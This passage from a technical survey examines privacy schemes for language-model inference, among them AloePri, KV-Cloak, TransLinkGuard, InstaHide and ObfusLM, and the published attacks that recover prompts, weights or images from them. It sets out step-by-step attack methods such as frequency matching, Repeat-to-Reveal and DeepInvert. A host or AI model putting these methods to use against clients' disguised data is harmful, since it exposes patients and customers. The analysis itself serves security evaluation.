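AloePri gives each token a fixed substitute, so its disguised text is a substitution cipher with a very large alphabet. The simplest attack is frequency matching. The host ranks the disguised tokens by how often they occur, ranks the tokens of some public text the same way, and pairs tokens of equal rank.

More traffic makes the counts more reliable. Suppose one token makes up 0.10% of the hospital's text and another 0.11%. In 10,000 tokens, the expected counts are 10 and 11, but chance typically shifts each by about 3. In a million tokens, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,100, and chance typically shifts each by about 32, so the host can usually tell the two tokens apart. However, more traffic does not correct for differences between the hospital's vocabulary and that of the public text.

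Learned deciphering also uses the order of the tokens. The host replaces each disguised token with its frequency rank, so "no fever no rash no fever" becomes 1 2 1 3 1 2 whatever the substitutes were. Since the ranks don't depend on the key, the host can convert any amount of public text to ranks, train a language model to turn them back into words, and apply the model to the hospital's prompts.

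AloePri's designers tried both attacks on a collection of Chinese medical questions and answers. They varied how closely the attacker's reference text resembled the client's. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the deciphered text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attacker's reference text | Right token among 10 best guesses | Right token among 100 best guesses | BLEU of deciphered text |
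|---|---|---|---|
| General Chinese text | 0.14% | 1.01% | 0.01 |
| Other medical conversations | 0.43% | 3.83% | 0.55 |
| Another part of the same collection | 3.19% | 16.51% | 2.10 |

Even in the last case, the deciphered text is unreadable. But frequency matching was 16 to 23 times as successful with a sample of the same collection as with general text. Hospital notes follow templates, and a host may well obtain some from a former employee or an earlier leak. The host can also combine these attacks with the one on AloePri's weights, which recovered a quarter of the tokens from one Qwen3 model. Having a quarter of the text already filled in would make the rest much easier to decipher.

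*AlienLM* (2026) describes another fixed substitution, for commercial models whose weights customers cannot see. It reports that frequency matching recovered fewer than 0.01% of tokens, whichever public text the attacker used. The letters of an alphabet have fairly distinctive frequencies, but apart from a few very common tokens, a vocabulary has thousands of entries with similar frequencies.

That percentage counts vocabulary entries, so "the" counts the same as a rare token. In a vocabulary of 128,000, 0.01% is about 13 entries, but the dozen most common words make up roughly a fifth of ordinary English text. These words reveal little by themselves, though they help an attacker guess the words between them.

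A host that knows some of the original text can learn token substitutes without statistics. *AlienLM* also considers an observer who holds a limited number of texts in both plain and disguised form. Under a fixed substitution, each pair reveals the substitute for every token in it. If the hospital's system summarises incoming e-mail, the host can send it a long list of drug names and diagnoses, then read off the substitutes in the same order. The host will then recognise those words in every note until the client changes the permutation.

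Some information leaks even if the host deciphers nothing. If the same rare token appears in five notes, those notes may well concern the same patient.

### A prompt of one repeated token

KV-Cloak, the disguise for stored KV caches proposed in *Shadow in the Cache*, does use fresh randomness, but only in one of its four steps. It treats the value vectors of 16 consecutive tokens as the rows of a matrix and processes them as follows:

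1. It rotates the coordinates of every row in the same way.
2. It adds a marker, a fixed vector of positive numbers, to one row. An authorised reader later uses the marker to undo the shuffle.
3. It shuffles the rows, choosing a new order for every block.
4. It mixes the rows with a fixed orthogonal matrix.

KV-Cloak reuses the same rotation, marker and mixing matrix across requests. Its security argument relies mainly on the number of possible shuffles, 16! or about 2.1 × 10¹³.

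In November 2026, *When Shuffling Fails* presented an attack called Repeat-to-Reveal that makes the shuffle irrelevant. The attacker submits a prompt of one token repeated many times. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on its token, so all 16 rows are identical and shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. The protected block can therefore take just 16 forms, each produced by about 1.3 trillion different shuffles.

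The differences between these forms reveal the fixed secrets. For example, suppose a block has two tokens instead of 16, and each vector has two coordinates. After the rotation, both rows are (10, 20). The marker is (10, 5), and the mixing step turns the rows r₁ and r₂ into 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ and 0.8r₁ − 0.6r₂.

| Marked row | Rows before mixing | Rows the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | (20, 25) and (10, 20) | (20, 31) and (10, 8) |
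| Second | (10, 20) and (20, 25) | (22, 32) and (−4, 1) |

The attacker subtracts one observed block from the other and gets (−2, −1) and (14, 7). The repeated token cancels out, leaving rows that are −0.2 and 1.4 times the marker (10, 5). These factors are differences between the secret mixing coefficients, 0.6 − 0.8 and 0.8 − (−0.6).

With real blocks, the attacker works out the rest in three steps:

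1. It finds the marker's direction from such a difference. Because the mixing matrix is orthogonal, the difference is always √2 times as long as the marker, which gives the marker's length.
2. It works out the repeated token's contribution, which is the same in all 16 forms, and subtracts it. What remains of each form is the marker multiplied by one column of the mixing matrix. This reveals the columns, though not their order.
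3. It calculates its own token's value vector from the public model and compares it with the rotated version. One known vector would not determine an arbitrary rotation, but KV-Cloak rotates the coordinates in separate pairs, so each pair reveals its own angle.

The attacker can now undo the mixing and rotation in other people's blocks. It tries each of the 16 marker positions, compares the resulting rows with the first-layer values of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the position with the best match.

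Because the marker's position is random, the attacker needs about 54 blocks on average to see all 16 forms. In 100 trials with a small Qwen model, a 1,024-token prompt was long enough 60 times and a 2,048-token prompt was always long enough. The whole calibration took a second or two on the two models timed.

The attack ran on a GPU and recovered every token in every complete 16-token block from 3,000 real user prompts, on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also worked on caches taken from the serving program vLLM while it was running. It does not recover the order of tokens within a block. A language model used to guess the order put 29% of tokens in the right place and reconstructed one of 602 prompts exactly. The reconstructions had an average semantic similarity to the originals of 0.947, but random ordering within each block scored 0.817, so this measure depends only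 weakly on order.

An attacker can often identify a secret without knowing the order of its tokens. The researchers wrote 100 requests that each contained a password, card number, medical record number or similar secret. They gave the attacker the surrounding text and a list of 100 candidates for the secret. The right candidate ranked first alone in 95 cases. In the other five, it tied with one candidate made of the same tokens in a different order, so the expected success rate was 97.5%.

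To use Repeat-to-Reveal, an attacker must know the model, read the protected cache blocks, and have its own prompt processed under the same secrets as the victim's. An operator of a shared cache store could meet these conditions, but nobody has measured how often real services use the same secrets for different customers. A host that can read the GPU's working memory doesn't need the attack, because KV-Cloak protects only the stored cache. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on November 17, 2026.

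The same kind of prompt also reduces the shuffles in PermLLM and in a scheme by Thomas and colleagues to a few distinguishable arrangements. This alone does not break either scheme, since an attacker would still need a way to recover the remaining secrets.

### Noise from a fixed store

Reuse can also expose a provider's weights when the model runs on a customer's device. TransLinkGuard stores the weights in shuffled form on the customer's GPU. Inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), it masks each vector of intermediate values and shuffles it to match the weights, so that the customer cannot see the shuffle. The TEE must later subtract the mask's product with the weight matrix, and computing that product for a new mask is slow.

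Designers can avoid this work by storing about ten random vectors and their products in the TEE. Each new mask is then a random combination of these vectors, and the same combination of the stored products removes it. The coefficients are fresh each time, but all the masks lie in the same ten-dimensional space.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, used this to recover the secret shuffle. Suppose the TEE stores a single noise vector, which after shuffling is (3, 1, 2). The customer controls everything outside the TEE and can feed it any input:

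1. The customer sends a vector of zeros and gets back pure noise, perhaps (6, 2, 4). This reveals that the noise is always a multiple of (3, 1, 2).
2. The customer sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (15, 6, 10).
3. Only one position allows the customer to subtract 1 and be left with a multiple of (3, 1, 2). It is the second, which leaves (15, 5, 10), so the shuffle moves the first coordinate to the second position.

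With ten stored vectors, the customer needs at least ten samples of pure noise to describe the space. Saini and colleagues simulated a version of TransLinkGuard that uses stored noise. Their attack always succeeded with ten samples and never with fewer. It took 14,346 queries and about 6 minutes per layer for Llama-3-8B, and 101 minutes per layer for a 405-billion-parameter Llama. After recovering the shuffles, the customer had an exact copy of the model that ran at 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 for the protected version.

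Unlike ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio, this attack doesn't require the model to be derived from a public one.

Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, failed in a different way. They check the GPU's work by hiding test vectors, whose correct results the TEE already has, among the real data. If the GPU tampers with a test result, the TEE detects it. But each test vector is a combination of ten stored vectors, which lets the GPU distinguish it from the real data.

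An attacker who controls the GPU collects two groups of batches from unrelated requests. The real data in the two groups has nothing systematic in common, so the groups share only the directions of the test vectors. The attacker can then recognise every test, compute it correctly and falsify the rest. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of Soter, using random numbers in place of real intermediate values. The attack broke integrity, not confidentiality, so a hospital that relied on such tests could receive altered summaries that passed every check.

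Even when the TEE stored more vectors or combined a random subset of them for each mask, the attacks on both kinds of system succeeded every time. Attack time grew in proportion to the number of stored vectors, and the attacker needed more samples when the TEE used subsets. Memory also limits how many vectors the TEE can store, since 128 megabytes could hold at most about 56 per layer for Llama-3-8B.

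*Slalom at the Carnival*, a 2024 successor to Slalom, was supposed to guarantee the privacy of the client's input. It reduces the work of generating masks by deriving them from a public structure that the client can reuse. Merbaum and colleagues show that the version based on vector spaces can leak linear information about the input, which violates the guarantee.

Talaria's masks have the same weakness. If they all lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the input's, the host can combine the masked input's coordinates so that the mask cancels, which reveals the same combination of the real input's coordinates.

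A host attacking TransLinkGuard's stored noise must first find the space that contains the masks. If the space is public, the host can begin its attack with the first message. New random coefficients don't help in either case, because the masks are always in that space.

### What new secrets cost and what they stop

When a client changes its secret, what the host learned about the old one no longer helps it read new messages. The host can still read the old messages it has stored.

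An AloePri client that wants a new permutation has to transform the whole model again and upload it. Both steps together take about seven minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit connection, so a hospital could do them every night. DeepSeek would take about eleven hours.

Changing the secret every night would limit frequency matching to one day's text. It would also make the substitutes that the host learned from its e-mail useless, at least until the host sent another. It would not help against the attack that compares AloePri's weights with the public model, because the host would receive new weights to compare after each change.

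The same problem limits the benefit of changing KV-Cloak's secrets on a schedule. *When Shuffling Fails* reports that after the researchers replaced the rotation, the marker and the mixing matrix, the attacker's old estimates recovered only 0.4% of tokens, but one new prompt of repeated tokens brought recovery back to 100%. Replacing only the marker and the mixing matrix reduced recovery to 1.7%. This is useful because an operator can build the rotation into the model's weights and may not want to change it often.

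The operator therefore has to give each customer or each request its own secrets, so that the attacker and the victim don't share them. Customers then can't share cached blocks for text they have in common, such as the standard instructions at the start of a prompt, unless the operator protects that text separately.

Even a new secret for every block does not hide properties that rotations preserve. The researchers tested a variant of KV-Cloak with an attack that uses the eigenvalues of VVᵀ, where V holds the value vectors of one block. These 16 numbers depend on the vectors' lengths and their similarity to one another, and rotating the rows or columns of V does not change them. Without sending any prompts of its own, the attacker picked the true block of text from 100 candidates in 43% of cases for a Qwen model and 67% for a Llama model. GELO's new matrix for every batch likewise prevents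 an attacker from reusing a calibration, but the host can still analyse each batch separately.

An ordinary cipher is a better remedy for a stored cache, because nobody needs to compute on the data while it is in storage. A trusted component can encrypt the cache and decrypt it before the model uses it again. *When Shuffling Fails* proposes such a system, VeilKV, which also detects tampering and lets customers share public text.

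The table compares how long each system took to protect and restore the cache of Llama-3.1-8B. The ranges run from prompts of 32–63 tokens to prompts of 512–767 tokens.

| | Protecting the cache | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| KV-Cloak | 32–33 ms | 50–52 ms |
| VeilKV | 103–555 ms | 37–494 ms |

VeilKV is slower mainly because it moves the cache to the CPU for encryption. A half-second delay would be noticeable in a conversation, but a hospital preparing summaries overnight could easily accept it.

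Fresh noise adds much more delay for a TEE that masks data during the computation. When Saini and colleagues tested the protected Llama-3-8B with a 128-token prompt, the first token took 3.61 seconds with stored noise and 187 seconds with fresh noise for every vector. With eight simultaneous requests, fresh noise reduced the speed from 18.6 tokens per second to 0.5. Fresh noise stops both of their attacks because the masks no longer lie in a small space, but few customers would accept the delay.

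The TEE could instead prepare single-use masks while it is idle, as Slalom does, but it would have to store them. For the one weight matrix per layer that TransLinkGuard masks in this way, the masks and their products would take up about 2.4 megabytes per token, or 470 megabytes for a 200-token answer.

Masks based on learning parity with noise (LPN) avoid most of the work of removing new noise, and they are not confined to a smaller space that the host could filter out, but they need a lot of memory. With the code that Maverick uses, the table for that matrix would take about 1.9 gigabytes per layer, or 60 gigabytes for the whole model. A large server with a modern TEE might have room for it, but a phone would not.

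## Can disguised text or images stay useful and stay private?

Fresh secrets stop attacks that depend on reuse, but an attacker can still learn from data whose disguise is used only once. An ordinary model can learn from disguised data only if the disguise preserves the patterns the model needs, and an attacker can train its own model to read those patterns.

The debate over disguised data began with outsourced training. Several hospitals, for example, might want to train one model on all their X-rays without showing the images to whoever runs the training. One proposed solution is instance encoding, in which each hospital disguises its images once and then lets anyone train an ordinary model on the disguised versions.

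### InstaHide's mixed images

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed the best-known scheme of this kind. To disguise a private image, the hospital proceeds as follows:

1. It picks another private image and, in the version with the stronger security claim, two or four images from a large public collection.
2. It averages all the images with random weights that add up to 1, none of them above 0.65.
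3. It tosses a coin for each pixel and, on heads, changes the sign of the pixel's value.
4. It mixes the labels of the two private images with the same weights.

For example, take three pixels from each image. The private images are (4, −6, 2) and (2, 4, −8), with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and the public image is (2, 0, 8), with a weight of 0.25. The weighted average is (3, −2, 1). If the coin comes up heads only for the first pixel, the hospital releases (−3, −2, 1).

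The hospital makes a new encoding of every image on each training pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.7% with two public images per encoding, and training took less than 5% longer. Training with differential privacy reached 72.0% accuracy.

The security argument again relied on counting the possibilities. With 14 million public images to choose from, an attacker would have to try about 10¹⁴ pairs, or guess the sign of every pixel. Huang and colleagues conjectured that no attack is much faster. They related the search to a known hard problem, but only for worst-case images, and acknowledged that real images are not worst-case.

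The sign flips imitate a one-time pad, which hides each bit completely by flipping it at random. But changing the sign of 3 gives −3, which still reveals the 3. A footnote in the InstaHide paper states that flipping signs at random amounts to keeping only each pixel's absolute value.

### Recovering the images

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke InstaHide later the same year. The designers had trained a network to restore the flipped signs and got only half of them right. The new attack ignores the signs:

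1. The attacker replaces every pixel with its absolute value.
2. It trains a neural network to recognise when two encodings contain the same private image. The network was right 91% of the time.
3. It uses the network's scores to sort the encodings into groups that share a private image.
4. It reads the mixing weights from the labels and searches for the private images that best explain all the encodings together. The public images differ from one encoding to the next, so they largely average out.

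InstaHide's designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, and each encoding also included four public images. The attack produced nearly identical copies of all 100 private images in less than an hour.

Mixing in more public images would not have helped. The attack treats their sum as random noise, and this approximation gets better as the number of images grows. Releasing fewer encodings would have helped, since each private image in the challenge appeared in about 100 of them. But accurate training needs many encodings. In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues attacked single encodings, each a mixture of one private image and three public ones. An attacker who had the collection of 9,900 public images identified all three in 69% of cases and could subtract them from the encoding.

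### The impossibility theorem

The same paper also gives general proofs, since breaking one scheme does not show that all such schemes must fail. In these proofs, an encoder disguises the inputs and an ordinary learning algorithm trains a model on the encodings. The model learns to answer a yes-or-no question about the inputs, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. The paper defines privacy with a variant of the game described earlier. The attacker picks a question and two inputs, x₀ and x₁, that have the same correct answer, then sees an encoding of one of them, possibly mixed with other random inputs, and guesses which one was encoded. The two inputs must have the same answer because the scheme reveals the answers, or labels, anyway.

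The main theorem for instance encoding has three premises:

- **Many questions.** The same encoding has to serve m different questions. For any fixed list of m answers, a random input must disagree with at least a share γ of the list, with probability at least 99%.
- **Accuracy on encoded inputs.** For each question, a model trained on encodings answers wrongly for at most a share ε of encoded inputs. Training may sometimes fail, in which case the attacker repeats it.
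- **Access.** The attacker can draw typical inputs, encode them, label them and run the learning algorithm.

Under these premises, some attacker answers "x₁" more often when x₁ is the right answer than when it is wrong, and the difference in probability is at least

0.99 − ε/γ.

The attacker trains one model per question, runs them all on the encoding, and measures the mismatch, which is the fraction of their answers that differ from the correct answers for x₀. If the encoding came from x₀, the models get a fraction ε of the questions wrong on average, so the mismatch reaches γ with probability at most ε/γ. If it came from x₁, the mismatch reaches γ with probability at least 99%. With ε = 10% and γ = 40%, these probabilities differ by at least 0.74, so the attacker guesses correctly at least 87% of the time.

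A second theorem covers encoders that process a whole dataset at once. It requires the scheme to reach only 51% accuracy on ordinary inputs, both for one balanced question and for the same question with its answers reversed. There must also be a second, different balanced question. An attacker can then tell apart two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example, but the guaranteed difference in probability is only about 1/(3n), or less than 0.0001 for 5,000 examples. A hospital might well accept such a scheme, even though a cryptographer would reject it.

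The theorems leave only one option for an encoder that serves a single question. It could replace each X-ray with the correct diagnosis, which hides everything else about the patient but requires the encoder to make the diagnosis itself. Carlini and colleagues prove a similar result in general. If encodings of inputs with the same answer are hard to tell apart, and a model can still get useful answers from them, then anyone can use the scheme to build a nearly perfect classifier. So if nobody can answer a question nearly perfectly, any useful encoding for it must leak.

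All three theorems are about telling inputs apart. They do not show that an attacker can rebuild an image, and the paper says so.

### NeuraCrypt's secret network

The theorems also assume that the attacker can run the encoder, and a secret key would prevent that. *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network with random, secret weights as the encoder. The hospital cuts each X-ray into patches, passes them through the network, adds a secret vector that marks each patch's position, processes them once more and shuffles them. It then publishes the encoded patches with the diagnosis.

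Yala's team proved perfect privacy for an ideal encoder, picked at random from all the ways of swapping images that have the same label. Nobody can pick such an encoder without knowing every possible image and its label, so NeuraCrypt approximates it with a random network. The paper states that its theory does not guarantee the security of that network.

The designers published a challenge in which the attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in shuffled order and has to pair them up. Random guessing would get one pair right on average. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 pairs in under six hours on one machine. Using encoders they had sampled themselves, they trained a network to judge whether a patch and an encoding belonged together. The network was right at most 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but combining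 the evidence from many patches and images was enough to pair up the whole set.

This attacker already had the original X-rays, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. But the attack also recovers the secret encoder. About 60 correctly paired images contain enough numbers to determine its 30 million weights. With the encoder, an attacker can test guesses about any later image.

### Four ways to disguise text

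The same question arises when a hospital sends a prompt to a language model. Text disguises mostly use four techniques, often in combination.

The client can permute the vocabulary, as in AloePri. SentinelLMs does this and also applies the same reflection and shift to all the embeddings, which preserves the distances between them.

ObfusLM, by Lin and colleagues, also permutes the vocabulary, but it mainly mixes the embeddings of similar tokens. Suppose "fever" has the embedding (4, 1), "cough" (3, 2) and "rash" (2, 3). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new embedding for "fever" is (3.3, 1.7), which is closer to the original embedding for "cough" than to its own. The client computes the weights from the similarities between tokens, adds noise to them, and uses the same weights to mix the rows of the final matrix, so the response is also disguised. The host then has to fine-tune the model,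 because the altered embeddings would otherwise make its output much worse.

A third technique replaces tokens at random. In Santext, any token in the vocabulary can be the substitute, but similar tokens are far more likely, so "fever" is more likely to become "temperature" than "invoice". The host runs the model on the altered text.

Finally, the client can run the first few layers itself and add noise to the hidden states before sending them. Before adding noise, DP-Forward rescales the hidden states to a fixed overall size, which limits how much any one input can affect them. As in SpliTEE, a smaller ε means more noise.

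ObfusLM also has a claimed guarantee, (k, ε)-anonymity. Each token must have a group of at least k tokens, and no set of possible disguised embeddings can be more than e^ε times as likely for that token as for another in the group. At ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. Lin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who sees a disguised embedding most likely has at best a 1 in k chance of picking the right token. They exclude unusual tokens that are not similar enough to any others, which in a patient note could include rare drugs and diseases.

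The definition also applies to each token separately. Even if "fever", "cough" and "rash" are equally plausible for one position, the next words may reveal the original word, as "of 39 degrees" would reveal "fever".

### Learning from prompts nobody has labelled

ObfusLM tests its disguised embeddings against two kinds of attack. One looks up the nearest public embedding, and the other, InvBert, trains a model to turn disguised embeddings back into tokens. On a set of film reviews, the first recovered 20% of tokens and the second recovered 28%.

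InvBert needs training examples with known answers. The host does not know the client's secrets, so it disguises public text with its own secrets and trains the model on the result. The model overfits to the host's secrets and often fails on text disguised with the client's.

In August 2026, Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, presented an attack that also learns from the client's real prompts, although the host does not know what they say. It trains a model in two alternating ways:

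1. With labelled examples, the model sees public text in disguise and learns to name the tokens, as in InvBert. For ObfusLM, the host uses seven disguised copies of the target model, each with different secrets, so that the attack model learns what they have in common.
2. With unlabelled prompts, the host hides about 20% of the positions in one copy of a disguised prompt and 40% in another. A slowly changing average of earlier versions of the model ranks the likely tokens in the first copy. The current model has to give similar probabilities for the second copy, where it has less to go on.

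The second exercise forces the model to work out tokens from their neighbours. This works because the disguise has to preserve the relations between words; otherwise the language model couldn't use the text either. The first guesses can be wrong, because the correct token is usually among the hundred most likely early in training, and the exercise gradually moves it up the ranking.

The researchers tested nine defences, five tasks and four models, though not in every combination. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a small language model, used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without protection, its accuracy was 95.4%. ObfusLM uses ε = 0.1, and every other scheme except SentinelLMs and Datamix uses ε = 3.

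| Scheme | Technique | Accuracy on the task | Tokens recovered, best earlier attack | Tokens recovered, DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | Permutation | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Datamix | Mixing | 90.0% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| Santext | Substitution | 84.6% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Custext | Substitution | 93.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| TextObfuscator | Mixing and noise | 90.7% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
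| ObfusLM | Permutation and mixing | 86.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |

DeepInvert improves on InvBert by far the most against ObfusLM, and less against random substitution. A substitute is usually similar to the original word but does not identify it, so any attack must infer the exact word from the context, which InvBert already does.

The attack achieved 73.5% recovery when its unlabelled examples included the prompts under attack. When Huang and colleagues replaced these with 1,821 other prompts, recovery fell to 54.5%, and with no unlabelled prompts it was 34.4%. The 73.5% figure is still realistic for a host, because a host can store the traffic it wants to read and train on it later. When the host's labelled text came from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, the attack recovered 47.1%.

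DeepInvert recovered 80.4% of all tokens, and 76.9% of those an AI model had marked as sensitive, from medical exam questions put to Llama-3-8B and disguised with ObfusLM at ε = 1. In one case it recovered a patient's age, her sex and the antidepressant she was taking, but turned nausea into diarrhoea, a major depressive disorder into a minor one and a pulse of 132 into 110. These plausible errors would mislead someone who needed exact clinical details, but a curious employee could still learn that she was being treated for depression.

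### Where the noise held

DP-Forward and CAPE, two schemes that add noise to hidden states, resisted the attack at low values of ε while the model still classified film reviews well. One explanation is that the classifier makes only one yes-or-no decision and can combine weak evidence from the whole sentence. The attacker has to identify every token separately, and the noise makes each one uncertain.

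This result depends on the settings. In tests by Lin and colleagues on the same collection of reviews, DP-Forward reduced accuracy to 52.5%, little better than guessing. CAPE kept accuracy at 81.0%, but the InvBert attack recovered 97.3% of the tokens. A hospital therefore has to measure accuracy and leakage at the same noise level rather than rely on a scheme's name.

On harder tasks, there was no longer a workable compromise between privacy and usefulness. When the model had to label each word as a person, place or organisation, both schemes scored zero at every noise level tested. On the medical questions, Llama's answers had a word-overlap score of 0.80 without protection. DP-Forward at ε = 15 limited the attack to recovering 8.4% of tokens, but the score fell to 0.02. DPNR, a weaker noise scheme, kept the score at 0.73 but let the attack recover 95.3% of tokens.

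The same noise can also protect one model much more than another. Llama's hidden states were on average about 6.5 times as large as DPNR's noise, but those of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were only 1.5 times as large. On Qwen, the attack recovered 33.1% of tokens, and the model's answers were useless.

These results fit the theorem's first premise. Sentiment classification involves a single question about the text, so a scheme can discard whatever is not needed to answer it. Summarising a patient note requires the drug names, the doses and the word "no", so the encoding has to retain enough information to answer many questions about the note.

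For tasks that need little, researchers can now calculate some protection instead of only testing for it. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, prove a minimum average error for any attempt to reconstruct an input, even by an attacker who knows the encoder and the distribution of the data. What matters is how strongly the encoder preserves each direction in the data, relative to the noise. Suppose there are two directions, with strengths of 1 and 99, and the attacker knows nothing about the data in advance. An earlier bound used only the sum of the strengths and guaranteed a mean squared error of 2/(1 + 99) = 0.02. The new one treats each direction separately and guarantees

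(1/1 + 1/99)/2 ≈ 0.51.

The guarantee can hold without noise if the encoder always discards the same directions completely. But Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a diagnosis can leak even when the average error is large, so they extend the bound to measures that reflect what an image shows. Their experiments use small images. The proofs also require continuous data, and tokens come from a finite list, so the bounds do not directly cover prompts.

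### Why encryption escapes

The general objection does not hold for every useful computation. In encrypted inference, a host can run Llama on CKKS ciphertexts and return a correct answer, but it cannot tell two prompts of equal length apart if the scheme's hardness assumption holds.

The theorem assumes accuracy on encoded inputs, and that assumption fails for CKKS encryption. The attacker in the theorem trains models on encodings and reads their answers. A host could also train models on CKKS ciphertexts and apply them to a new ciphertext, but the answers would be encrypted too, and only the client can decrypt them. Masks based on learning parity with noise (LPN) also prevent the host from reading the answers, because it sees only masked products.

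The objection therefore applies to schemes that let the host read a useful result. InstaHide had to allow this because its purpose was to let others train a working model with their usual software. Carlini and colleagues explain why such schemes cannot match secure multi-party computation if each hospital sends only one message. A host that can train a readable model on the encodings from hospitals A and B can also replace B's with encodings of data it chooses and train again. By repeating this, it can learn many things about A's patients.

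However, hiding the result from the host does not keep the prompts private. ObfusLM also returns its responses in substitute tokens that only the client can translate, but DeepInvert still recovers the prompts. The host can train the attack on disguises made with its own secrets, and some of what the attack learns also applies to the client's disguises. Training on ciphertexts would not help, because they look random without the key.

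### Changing the weights as well

Defenders of obfuscation can answer this objection without turning to encryption. A scheme that changes only the data has to keep it close to the original, or the model will not work. If the client also transforms the model's weights to match, as in covariant obfuscation, the data can look completely different and the model still works. The objection applies only to data that an ordinary model can use, and an ordinary model cannot use this data.

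ObfusLM+ extends ObfusLM. Besides mixing similar tokens, it mixes and shuffles the coordinates of the embeddings and changes the weights of every layer to match. The table compares the two versions on Llama-3-8B under a nearest-neighbour attack. Answer quality is a word-overlap score out of 100.

| | Alpaca: answer quality | Alpaca: tokens recovered | Databricks: answer quality | Databricks: tokens recovered |
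|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.5 | – | 70.3 | – |
| ObfusLM | 70.9 | 15.4% | 57.2 | 23.8% |
| ObfusLM+ | 66.1 | 0% | 49.0 | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence of security. A nearest-neighbour attack compares disguised embeddings with the public ones coordinate by coordinate, so shuffling the coordinates would defeat it even if the scheme did nothing else. A shuffle alone gives little protection, because vocabulary matching sorts the coordinates before comparing them.

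AloePri is a stronger test of the reply, because it changes the weights more thoroughly and loses less accuracy. Huang and colleagues did not attack it, since its code was not public. Their method might be less effective against AloePri than against ObfusLM, but a host that knows how AloePri works can prepare any number of practice copies, each with its own keys.

The reply is correct that useful data does not have to resemble the original. But the client has to give the transformed weights to the host, and for an open-weight model the host also has the originals. The attack on AloePri's weights compares the two sets, so it does not depend on any pattern in the disguised text. Encrypted inference avoids this problem because the weights can stay public and unchanged, so they contain no information about the client's key.

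## What counts as evidence that an unproved scheme is secure?

Nobody outside AloePri's team has published an attack on it, so the evidence for its security comes from its designers, who report scores from attacks they ran and formulas that bound what an attacker can learn. Designers of other unproved schemes rely on the same two kinds of evidence. A hospital needs to know what each kind can establish before it relies on a claim such as "less than 5% of tokens recovered".

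### What a recovery score measures

Perfect-prompt recovery is the share of prompts that an attacker rebuilds with no errors. A high score shows that a scheme is insecure, as it did when Thomas and colleagues rebuilt nearly every shuffled prompt they tried. But a low score is only weak evidence of security, because an attacker that gets 999 of every 1,000 tokens right may still score zero.

The token recovery rate measures partial success, but it counts every token equally. Suppose the hospital sends a 1,000-token patient note and the host recovers 5% of it, or 50 tokens. If these are commas and words such as "the" and "of", the host learns almost nothing. But they could instead be the patient's name, date of birth, HIV diagnosis and current drugs.

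An average token recovery rate does not show how the recovered tokens are distributed across notes. A host that recovers 5% of the tokens in 1,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each might have 50 scattered tokens from every note, or it might have read 50 notes in full and nothing of the other 950. Perfect-prompt recovery, the share of notes recovered in full, would be zero in the first case and 5% in the second.

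Some researchers therefore score sensitive tokens separately. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Collaborative Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the AloePri paper, counts personal details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. The table shows how much the researchers recovered from four disguised models with a vocabulary-matching attack on the weights.

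| Model | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 25.05% | 1.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32 billion | 10.10% | 2.63% |
| Qwen3-MoE, 30 billion | 5.91% | 2.43% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 2.57% | 0% |

The attack recovered two and a half times as many tokens from the first model as from the second but fewer personal details, so neither score can replace the other. A host could also learn a diagnosis, which the count of names and addresses would miss.

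The gap between the two scores can also depend on the attack. When Huang and colleagues tested the older InvBert attack on medical questions disguised with ObfusLM, it recovered 45.7% of all tokens but only 34.5% of the sensitive ones. DeepInvert nearly closed that gap, so InvBert's lower score on sensitive tokens reflected a weakness in the attack rather than better protection.

Both scores count a recovered word as wrong even if it means nearly the same thing as the original. In a film review that DeepInvert reconstructed, for example, "movie" in place of "film" counted as an error. Scores for similarity of meaning are meant to correct this. A program turns the original and recovered texts into vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

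Unrelated texts rarely score zero on this scale, so a single score is hard to interpret. Against AloePri on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an attack that recovered no tokens scored 0.42, while one that recovered 13.5% of them scored 0.31. A score is meaningful only when compared with that of a text the attacker could have produced without seeing the prompt.

Testing whether an attacker can pick the true secret from a list of candidates is more demanding of a scheme than testing whether the attacker can rebuild the secret exactly, and it is closer to the game that defines provable security. The attack in *When Shuffling Fails* rebuilt only one of 602 prompts exactly, but it almost always picked the right secret out of 100 candidates. A host that wants to know which of several diagnoses a patient has only needs to pick from a list.

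### A score covers only the attacks tried

An attack's recovery score is a lower limit on what the host can learn. If one attack recovers 5% of the tokens, the best attack recovers at least 5% and possibly all of them. For example, against the same version of ObfusLM, InvBert recovered 26.2% of tokens and DeepInvert recovered 73.5%.

The most informative attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker studies the scheme and designs the attack to exploit its weaknesses. A standard attack may fail only because it doesn't suit the scheme. For example, AloePri's key matrices change every coordinate of an embedding, so it is unsurprising that the nearest-neighbour attack scored zero.

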